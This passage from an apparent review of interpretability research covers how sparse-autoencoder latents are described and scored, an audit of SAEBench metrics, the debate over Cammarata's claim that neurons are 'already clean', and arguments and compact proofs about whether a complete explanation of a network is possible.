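Dictionaries are far too large for people to describe by hand, so researchers have language models write and grade the descriptions. In a typical example, Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 random latents. For each one, they gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly and asked for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o mini used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the latent. Of these, 50 activated it to various degrees and 50 were random texts that didn't. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

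This test has several variants. In "detection", the grader picks out whole texts, as above. In "fuzzing", which Heap and colleagues mainly used, the grader sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In "simulation", the original method, the grader predicts how strongly each token activates the latent, and the predictions are compared with the real values, but this takes a lot of compute.

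These scores don't distinguish precision from recall. A latent described as "Christmas" has high precision if it is active only when a text is about Christmas, and high recall if it is active whenever a text is about Christmas. A latent can have one without the other, and a complete explanation needs both.

A description can be too narrow and still score well. Suppose a latent's 15 strongest examples are all about Christmas, but many of the weaker ones are about Easter or Diwali. A describer shown only those 15 writes "Christmas". The description is then tested on 50 activating texts, 30 about Christmas and 20 about other holidays, and 50 random texts. A perfect grader accepts the 30, wrongly rejects the 20 and correctly rejects all 50 random texts. The score is 80%, even though the description misses 40% of the activating texts. If the test had also used only the strongest activations, the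 score would have been 100%.

The Arabic latent in the one-layer model is a mild real example, because its weak activations fell on non-Arabic text more often than its strong ones did.

Recall is a bigger problem, because the usual test hardly measures it. Suppose one text in 500 mentions Christmas and the latent is active on only half of those, perhaps because a "Christmas tree" latent has absorbed the rest. About one random text in 1,000 would then mention Christmas without activating the latent. The test's 50 random texts have only a 5% chance of including such a text, so the score will rarely reflect the problem. Measuring recall requires searching for texts that fit the description and checking whether the latent is active on them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that precision and recall trade off as L0 changes, so a dictionary tuned for one may do badly on the other.

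Descriptions can also be wrong. In one of Heap and colleagues' random models, the strongest examples for a latent came from "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The latent was just responding to the letters "Stark", but the language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Anyone who read only that description would think the latent represented a fairly abstract concept.

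A high average description score also doesn't mean that a dictionary covers many of the model's features. Heap and colleagues trained some very small dictionaries, with only four latents active at a time. These were clearly worse at reconstruction and splicing than much larger dictionaries, but their description scores were similar. The average includes only the latents in the dictionary, so features without a latent don't lower it.

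### An audit of the benchmarks

Most comparisons between dictionaries now use SAEBench, which includes several of the scores described above. Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, audited six of its scores in 2026. He repeated each test with different random seeds, tracked the scores as dictionaries trained, and checked some of the scores on artificial data with known features.

Two scores did very badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men, then removes the latents for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for one category, such as a profession, and measures whether this damages the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for similar categories. Both scores depend on N, the number of latents removed.

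The first problem is noise. Chanin estimated how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is reliable:

| Score | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Classification with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
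| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with N = 50, the difference has to be almost as large as the score itself. The row with 5 datasets also applies to the frozen dictionaries, because Korznikov and colleagues used that test. Their best frozen dictionary scored 0.03 below the trained one, about the size of the noise between two single runs. They averaged over three runs, which reduces the noise, but some of the apparent closeness may come from the test's low sensitivity.

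With N = 500, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. For the artificial data, Chanin built a perfect dictionary out of the true features, but it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries on SCR at the standard setting of N = 10. With N = 500, dictionaries that had recovered the features better tended to get lower SCR scores (rank correlation −0.64). TPP at its standard setting had essentially no correlation with how well dictionaries recovered the features. Chanin recommends using neither score, which seems right.

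Classification was the best of the scores he could check this way, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 on features the dictionaries could be expected to learn. But a near-perfect classification score doesn't mean the directions are right, because the score reaches its ceiling early. With 16 latents, nearly every trained dictionary classified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

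Even the better scores often fail to distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin compared four variants of one design, with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures distinguished them with any confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

In this audit, Chanin could not check description scores or causal editing against known features, because artificial data has no text to describe and no model to edit. So the low noise in description scores shows only that they are repeatable. Most of the work also used a single small language model. Still, a claim has very little support if a paper bases it on SCR or TPP, or on a small lead in a single run of almost any of these scores.

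### What a claim of completeness has to pass

Someone who claims that a set of features is complete should be able to show that it passes these checks:

1. The training method recovers known features from artificial data or a board game. If it doesn't, good reconstruction is no evidence that the latents are features.
2. The dictionary clearly beats controls with random parts, and the same method gives clearly worse results on an untrained model. Otherwise the score may come from the size of the dictionary or from the words in the text. Korznikov and colleagues advise training the controls on the same data with the same settings and reporting the gap for each score separately.
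3. The latents that the explanation relies on reappear with other seeds and at other widths. If they don't, they may be one arbitrary division among many.
4. Each important latent is active whenever its description holds, including in specific and unusual cases. This is the check that exposes absorption.
5. Each description also predicts weak activations, on texts that the describer has not seen. This exposes descriptions that fit only the strongest examples.

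For a claim about one latent, such as the one for Arabic, the last three checks matter most, and a full inventory is unnecessary. To support a claim that they have found all the features, researchers also need to list things the model is known to represent, without looking at the dictionary, and count how many have a latent. The London boroughs and the chess board are the best examples of such lists so far, and the dictionaries were far from complete on both.

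## Using the model's own neurons as the units of explanation

Dictionaries miss features, absorb others and change from one training run to the next, so some researchers have gone back to neurons. A neuron is an actual part of the model. It multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation a, and the MLP adds up the results:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' output weight vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, plus a constant vector in some models. A dictionary's decoder computes a sum of the same form, but the sum over neurons equals the layer's output exactly, so there is no reconstruction error and no need for an error node. There is also no second network to train.

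This also makes several of the usual scores useless. The full set of a model's neurons has an FVU of zero and a perfect splicing score, even if the model is untrained and nobody understands any of its neurons. Any gap in a neuron-based explanation must be in the descriptions of the neurons, the account of how they combine, or the account of attention, which has no neurons of this kind.

### Circuits made of neurons

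A common argument against using neurons was that circuits built from them would be far too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons should have used the neuron activations in the middle of the MLP instead of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis.

Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a grammar task. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their effect on this preference in 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average values. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. A perfect circuit would preserve the whole preference on its own, and removing it would eliminate the preference entirely.

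Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder latents. Switching to a different ranking method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. The older method is noisy because it averages the model's gradients over several steps between two inputs. RelP takes a single gradient through a version of the model that replaces nonlinear steps with linear ones. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect circuit. The comparison favored the autoencoders because their circuits could include error nodes.

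The circuit needs only two hundred neurons because the task is narrow. The average values come from similar sentences, so they already contain much of what makes the model expect a verb, and the circuit only has to determine whether that verb should be singular or plural. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Reaching 80% of the preference took about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons.

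Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large effect and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", which match groups that Anthropic's researchers found in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

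This is good evidence that some neurons have readable roles and that the model uses them. It is weaker evidence about the whole circuit, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because they were readable and left out the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. RelP also freezes attention patterns, so these circuits, like attribution graphs, don't explain how those patterns form.

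### The claim that networks are "already clean"

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, 15 October 2026) makes the much larger claim that most neurons in modern models are understandable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the evidence that had turned the field away from neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was the standard illustration of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, which appear in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases show that the new description predicts something beyond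 cats and cars. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their shared feature. "V shape" alone may therefore not be a sufficient description.

The same early work on InceptionV1 included a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Researchers interpreted this as superposition, with the car feature stored across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

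He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were interpretable, while 99 to 100% of the new version's were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has many neurons for particular kinds of car. If other researchers confirm this, it is the essay's strongest evidence, because under superposition, a network with too few neurons should mix unrelated things in the same neuron.

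Single neurons may not reveal everything in the original network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. In a passage quoted by the blog thezvi, Cammarata describes another neuron that fired on "pr", on web addresses written in base64 and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that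 they contained "pr" words.

However, a determined reader can find a common theme in almost anything. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which come from Italy. That shared origin could be a coincidence, so testing the "made in Italy" explanation would require checking that Italian cheese activates the neuron and German sports cars don't.

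### Counting neurons with one main job

Cammarata's headline figures count "neuron poles", not neurons. In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) × u

Both g (the gate) and u are weighted sums of the MLP's inputs. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. Since u can have either sign, the activation a can too. An activation of 2 adds 2w to the residual stream, and an activation of −3 adds −3w, which points in the opposite direction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calls each sign of the activation a pole.

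In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often along with smaller, related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. They found similar results in much larger models.

The figures depend on judgement calls, such as how far to look into weak activations and whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Mistakes by the tools can also make a neuron look messier than it is. The same *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures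 nearer 97% in the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, but he warns that these samples are small.

He got a very different result in 2023, in a project he started at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and then tried to predict each neuron's activations from its description. About 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he has returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools.

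| | Units | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | Does a written description predict the activations? | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | Does the neuron have one main meaning? | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles | Does the pole have one main job? | About 90% |

The smaller sample matters little, since a random 500 neurons gives a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points. The two GPT-2 XL rows differ because they measure different things. A neuron can have one main meaning and still have activations that are hard to predict, for instance because nobody can say which weak cases activate it. The weights of GPT-2 XL haven't changed since 2023, so the whole increase comes from better tools and a different standard, but these two figures don't show how much each contributed.

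Comparing 1.7% with 90% is even worse, because the model and the unit also differ. Suppose a neuron's positive activations are all about tennis and its negative ones are all about tax. The neuron covers two topics, but each pole (the positive or negative side) covers only one, so counting poles instead of neurons raises the share of clean units from 0 to 100% without changing the model. Counting poles is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects, but the result should be labeled as a count of poles.

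### Objections to the essay

Some people at OpenAI greeted the essay as a historic moment, but interpretability researchers were mostly calmer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. A post quoted by thezvi lists Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 dictionary study, among the researchers who thought the essay was "fine", but doesn't include his reasons. thezvi considers the work valuable but in some ways overstated.

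In his essay, Cammarata anticipates the complaint about loose standards. He doesn't think the exact percentage matters much, and cares more about why several things share a neuron. If a neuron has two or three meanings that the network treats alike, he would count it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. He now considers monosemanticity "almost the wrong question", and prefers to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

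That is a fair answer to the objection that neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but it doesn't help much if the goal is a complete explanation. Predicting what the model does requires knowing every meaning and offshoot grouped in a neuron, whatever we call the neuron. A description of the "iy" neuron that left out "do it yourself" would be wrong on texts containing that phrase.

Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. Two neurons can also represent something together that neither represents alone. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

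Cammarata's main answer is that understanding some parts of a network makes the others easier to understand. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every solved clue limits the possible answers to its neighbours. He also argues that larger models help because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. These are reasons to expect progress, but they don't remove Nanda's worry, because the parts that remain unexplained may be the important ones. In the last step of his argument, which he calls "highly speculative", Cammarata suggests that a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs.

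### The companion paper and outside checks

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with the technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many active neurons matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every token. The loss rose by 2.9%. Even a small increase in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. If the normal loss were 2.0, it would rise by 0.058. In the earlier example, where a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2, that is like training the model with half as much compute.

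Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, according to which earlier parts of the model drive the neuron and how later parts use its output. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Grouping by circuit is a better standard than asking whether texts look similar, because it depends on what the model does with the neuron. There were exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare tornado mode, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

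Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and the researchers tested them in several ways:

- A second model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- With a neuron removed, putting back activations predicted from its description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This test covered strong activations.
- Text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

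These results go well beyond the 2023 project. The 95% figure is the least impressive of them. Random text rarely includes passages that fit a description but don't activate the neuron, so the test would seldom expose a description that is too broad. A wrong description would be unlikely to produce the third result, but that result concerns only the strongest activations.

Independently of Goodfire, inneratom-ai repeated the first experiment on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of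 ordinary, single-MLP models.

Even if every neuron had a perfect ten-word description, explaining one token in the largest Gemma model would therefore take almost three million words. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons because their circuit just had to choose between two forms of a verb, while these neurons have to preserve all of the model's predictions.

Goodfire's own figure of 7.8% of active neurons also rises to about 18% when the model's shared expert is included. This expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched in their experiment. inneratom-ai reduced the share to 12% by ranking all the neurons together. inneratom-ai's study is informal and should be checked, but it is the most direct outside test of the companion paper so far. A labelling study to test the 90% claim is still to come.

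*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, offers a different kind of evidence for using neurons as units of explanation. It examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which connects two topics that otherwise look unrelated. The automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

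Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts. So individual neurons may be interpretable even when no single neuron contains the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

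All of this evidence depends on which texts researchers try. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point about both Goodfire pieces and notes that a central reason for interpretability was to anticipate problems that appear in unexpected situations. An ordinary sample of text may never trigger a neuron's rare mode.

### From described neurons to an explained model

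The most convincing experiment would replace every neuron's activation, in every layer at once, with the value predicted from its description, and then have the model generate text. If the model still behaved as it did originally, including on rare and difficult prompts, the descriptions would contain most of what matters about the neurons. The 73% result is a first step, but small errors accumulate when a whole model runs on approximations, as they did when Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP with a transcoder. A control with the descriptions shuffled between neurons would show how much of any success is due to the descriptions.

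The poles that nobody understands need a separate test. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2 to 4% is 40,000 to 80,000 poles, and these could matter much more than their number suggests. Researchers could remove only these poles and measure the effect on the behaviours they care about. If the model's refusals of dangerous requests depended on them, an audit that found 96% of poles understandable would offer little reassurance.

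Nanda's objection about combinations is also testable. Researchers could use the descriptions to predict what happens when several neurons are active together, then force combinations that rarely occur in ordinary text and check the predictions against the results. If the predictions failed, the descriptions might each be accurate and still not explain the computation.

Even if all these tests succeeded, attention would still need to be explained. Neurons process each token's information separately, so they can't explain why "Aunt" leads the model back to "Sally" earlier in the text. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects the residual stream to need a different method and attention to need parameter decomposition.

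## Whether a complete explanation is possible in principle

All the methods so far leave part of the model unexplained. Better methods might close these gaps, or the gaps might follow from the way neural networks work. A network's weights are a complete explanation only in a trivial sense, so the question is whether a complete explanation can be much shorter than the weights and understandable to people.

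### Reasons to expect one

Optimists start from the fact that researchers can record every number in a network, change any of them and run it again, while biologists can't record every molecule in a cell. Hyperdimensional describes this as a big advantage over most of the natural sciences, even though the computations in a frontier model are almost as intricate as biochemistry. Simon and colleagues add that researchers know the exact equations by which a network learns, whereas scientists who study other complex systems usually have to infer the equations from observations.

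But being able to see everything in a network doesn't guarantee that it has a short description. Nobody can summarise a page of random digits, even though every digit is visible. The argument therefore needs a second premise, that networks are structured.

We have good reason to expect some structure in a trained network, because training favours reusable mechanisms. A mechanism that helps on many inputs usually lowers the training loss more than one that helps on a single input. For example, a table of sums for all pairs of numbers below 1,000 would need a million entries, while one procedure for adding digits and carrying covers them all. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms in some circuits stay fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when the components implementing them change. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* points to the readable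 circuits and meaningful structure in activations that researchers have already found.

But researchers found these examples by looking for structure, so the examples don't show how much of a network is structured. Training also rewards memorising a single fact if that helps predict the text. And a network can reuse a mechanism that doesn't correspond to any concept people have.

Cammarata's comparison with a crossword suggests that researchers might use the parts of a network they understand to work out the unfamiliar ones. If a neuron takes input from neurons for "Dallas" and "capital" and makes "Austin" more likely, it has few plausible roles. But wrong answers can fit together for a while even in a crossword, which is designed to have only one solution, and nobody designed a network to have only one interpretation. Researchers can, however, check each interpretation separately by changing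 that part of the network and seeing what happens.

Optimists also argue that the gaps found so far come from the tools, not the models. This was true in at least one case, where a BatchTopK dictionary found 3 of 3,200 features and a TopK dictionary found nearly all of them on the same artificial data, described earlier. But one can blame the tools for any failure, so the claim becomes testable only when someone predicts how much more a particular new tool will explain. Better tools also can't remove every difficulty, because some come from the models themselves. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, analyses scale poorly partly because the relevant computations can be spread over many components and over long stretches of generated text.

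### Computation that may not consist of features

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes the weak claim that "some or many features used by neural networks" are directions in the network's activations from the strong claim that all or nearly all features are. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak claim is good. But a catalogue of features can be a complete description only if the strong claim is true and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own.

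Smith doubts the assumption about meanings because it is unclear what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" covers many breeds, for example, and it is hard to say whether "dog" or "greyhound" is the simpler concept. Some directions might also have a function that doesn't correspond to anything in the text, like a variable in a computer program that counts how many times a step has run. The variable's function is precise, but you can only understand it if you understand the program. Smith saw something similar in small Pythia models, where several latents tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one circuit, although the examples that activated them most strongly in a large dataset suggested more specific meanings.

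Smith takes his case against the strong claim from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player still has to choose a move from that picture. If each choice required another representation, the chain would never end, so at some point the player must act without consulting one. The player's knowledge at that point is tacit, meaning it lies in how the parts behave and no single part represents it. Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If AlphaZero prefers a move because a very deep search gave it a better expected result, there may be nothing inside the program that represents that reason.

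This is a good argument against catalogues of features, but it doesn't rule out complete explanations. AlphaZero's search procedure is short, and anyone who has read it knows how AlphaZero chooses its moves. An explanation that includes algorithms as well as features could therefore cover tacit knowledge. Programmers wrote that search by hand, outside the network, and Smith offers it only as proof that tacit computation exists. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

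In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title should have said the hypothesis "is wrong". If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we can ask how the feature understands the concept, and so on without end. He thinks this regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that require each feature to have a single meaning. Someone who traces circuits can answer that a latent for Arabic doesn't need to understand anything, because they can trace its activity back through earlier latents to the characters in the text. Smith's objection applies to explanations that stop at "it has an Arabic feature", which leave open whether the model checks the alphabet or follows the grammar.

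In the discussion below the essay, Smith says that a mechanism with a clear function that is hard to express in terms of directions would count against the strong claim, and he cites the finding that some features take up more than one dimension. He also expected that if there were a true set of features, a large or well-tuned enough dictionary would settle on it, perhaps with a sudden change in the error curves. He knew of no sign of this, even in toy models. Defenders can keep the claim by loosening the definition of "linear". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes calling a representation linear if its features add together and scale with intensity, however many dimensions each one has. This definition fits the evidence better but makes the claim harder to refute.

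### Detail that no short account compresses

Another argument against completeness needs no assumptions about features. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ descriptions at least 20 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Most long strings have no useful summary in any language. If part of what a model has learned is like this, no method can compress it.

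Memorised facts are an obvious candidate for something that no short explanation can fully cover. Suppose a model has learned a million unrelated seven-digit phone numbers. Each takes about 23 bits, so any explanation that predicts all the model's answers must contain around 23 million bits for the numbers alone. Smith quotes the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, who thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", though Smith adds that Sutton might be wrong.

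Nobody has shown how much of a large model is memorised in this way, and an explanation might not need to list every entry. The rule "The model stores each number under a name and retrieves it when the name appears" is short and covers all million cases. Someone with that rule and a table of the numbers can predict every answer. Most people would say they understand a phone book without having memorised it.

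Interference between overlapping features is harder to explain because it may not even follow a general rule. A model with a million features has about half a trillion pairs. Each pair's effect may be tiny, and the effects may mostly cancel out, but this needs evidence. Calling the effects noise doesn't explain why the model works despite them.

### Features too rare to find

In the same 2024 update, Olah worried that some ordinary features are too rare to find, and he called them the "dark matter" of neural networks. Engels and colleagues later used the same phrase for the variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained. The two uses differ because rare features barely affect that variance.

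Anthropic trained a dictionary and found 13 million features in Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features, most of them much rarer. It might also have many features for individual memorised passages. He thought that the vast majority of features could be rare, although each rare feature would matter less, and that features below some frequency might be impossible to find.

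A dictionary a hundred times as large would have 1.3 billion latents. Training it would take up to 2,000 times as much compute if the scaling that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4 held, or up to 10,000 times as much if the data had to grow in proportion to the dictionary.

The model would have room for that many features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) cite a classical result that a layer can represent m features with a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k), if at most k features are active at once. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The result doesn't show how many features any real layer holds.

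Olah's estimate assumes that a model has a separate feature for each thing it can recall, and Smith questions this. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large enough dictionary could learn nine latents, one for every combination, when there are only six features. With ten properties of three values each, there would be 30 features and 59,049 combinations. A model might likewise represent a coffee shop by combining features for a street, a type of business and a name, though it would still have to store which ones go together. If so, some of the features thought to be missing don't exist, and a bigger dictionary would make the explanation worse.

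Researchers may also need a smaller dictionary when they know what they want to find. Suppose a coffee shop appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, but once in 10,000 tokens of text about its neighbourhood. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a dictionary trained on ordinary text would need about a billion live latents to include a feature for the shop, and one trained on the local text would need about 10,000. This method lets researchers look for almost any particular feature, but not list features that nobody has thought of. Olah says it is unclear whether someone will find a much more efficient kind of dictionary learning, and that this will determine whether the rarest features can be found.

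### Rival explanations that fit equally well

Even a good explanation might not be the only one, because different mechanisms can produce the same results in the limited number of experiments researchers run. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's singing at once, but a bird with permanent damage to that region recovers its song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions further along, so the immediate effect alone couldn't show whether the bird needed the silenced region to sing.

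Researchers have also explained the same neural network in different ways. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues studied small networks trained on group operations, such as working out the result of shuffling objects one way and then another. They concluded that the networks turn each shuffle into a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same model and task and concluded that it works with cosets, which are certain subsets of the possible shuffles.

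Rival explanations like these usually disagree about something, so a more demanding test can separate them. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted both explanations, and a new one, into mathematical proofs about the networks' accuracy. The new explanation gave better guarantees from shorter proofs, and according to the study, neither earlier explanation was complete. That is partly why the two had seemed equally good. The new explanation is also limited, since its guarantees came close to the true accuracy for only "a substantial fraction" of the networks.

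Some rival explanations may make the same predictions under every possible intervention. They might then be two ways of writing the same thing, like descriptions of one point in different coordinates, and either could be complete. We would have to give up the idea of a single correct list of features, which is already doubtful because feature dictionaries vary between training runs.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

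*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method behind that comparison. The method is the most rigorous test of completeness so far, because a proof has to account for everything the explanation leaves out.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

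A compact proof consists of a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number can't be higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a model therefore proves a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The length of the proof is the amount of computation the program needs.

Trying all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs proves the model's exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the model works. A shorter proof uses the mechanism. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model gives the right answer with each smaller number on its own, it also gives the right answer when several of them are mixed. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). Still shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, for instance by treating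 all sufficiently small numbers alike.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation with the cheapest approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

(The operations are rounded to powers of two. The last proof would have a clearer advantage in a larger model.)

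The true accuracy is the same in every row. The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they must assume worst-case values for whatever they don't calculate. Most circuit tests instead fill in average values for the unexplained parts.

A proof that treats a model's parts separately can guarantee much less than the model achieves. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but the proof must use the lowest value of each part, 0 and −10, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. To reduce this gap, Gross and colleagues moved the predictable part of one term into the other before finding the minimum of each. Without this step, their guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

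More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees for the same length of proof. According to the explanation, attention depends only on the size of each number, so a single simple pattern should describe the matrix that determines attention. In a typical model, that pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one. Gross and colleagues could prove higher accuracy for models in which it was stronger relative to the others. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity, however it was produced.

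The main obstacle was unstructured noise. Approximating the whole attention matrix by its main pattern caused only a small error. But Gross and colleagues also tried approximating the matrices that multiply together to form it. When they assumed that the errors in these approximations combined in the worst way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

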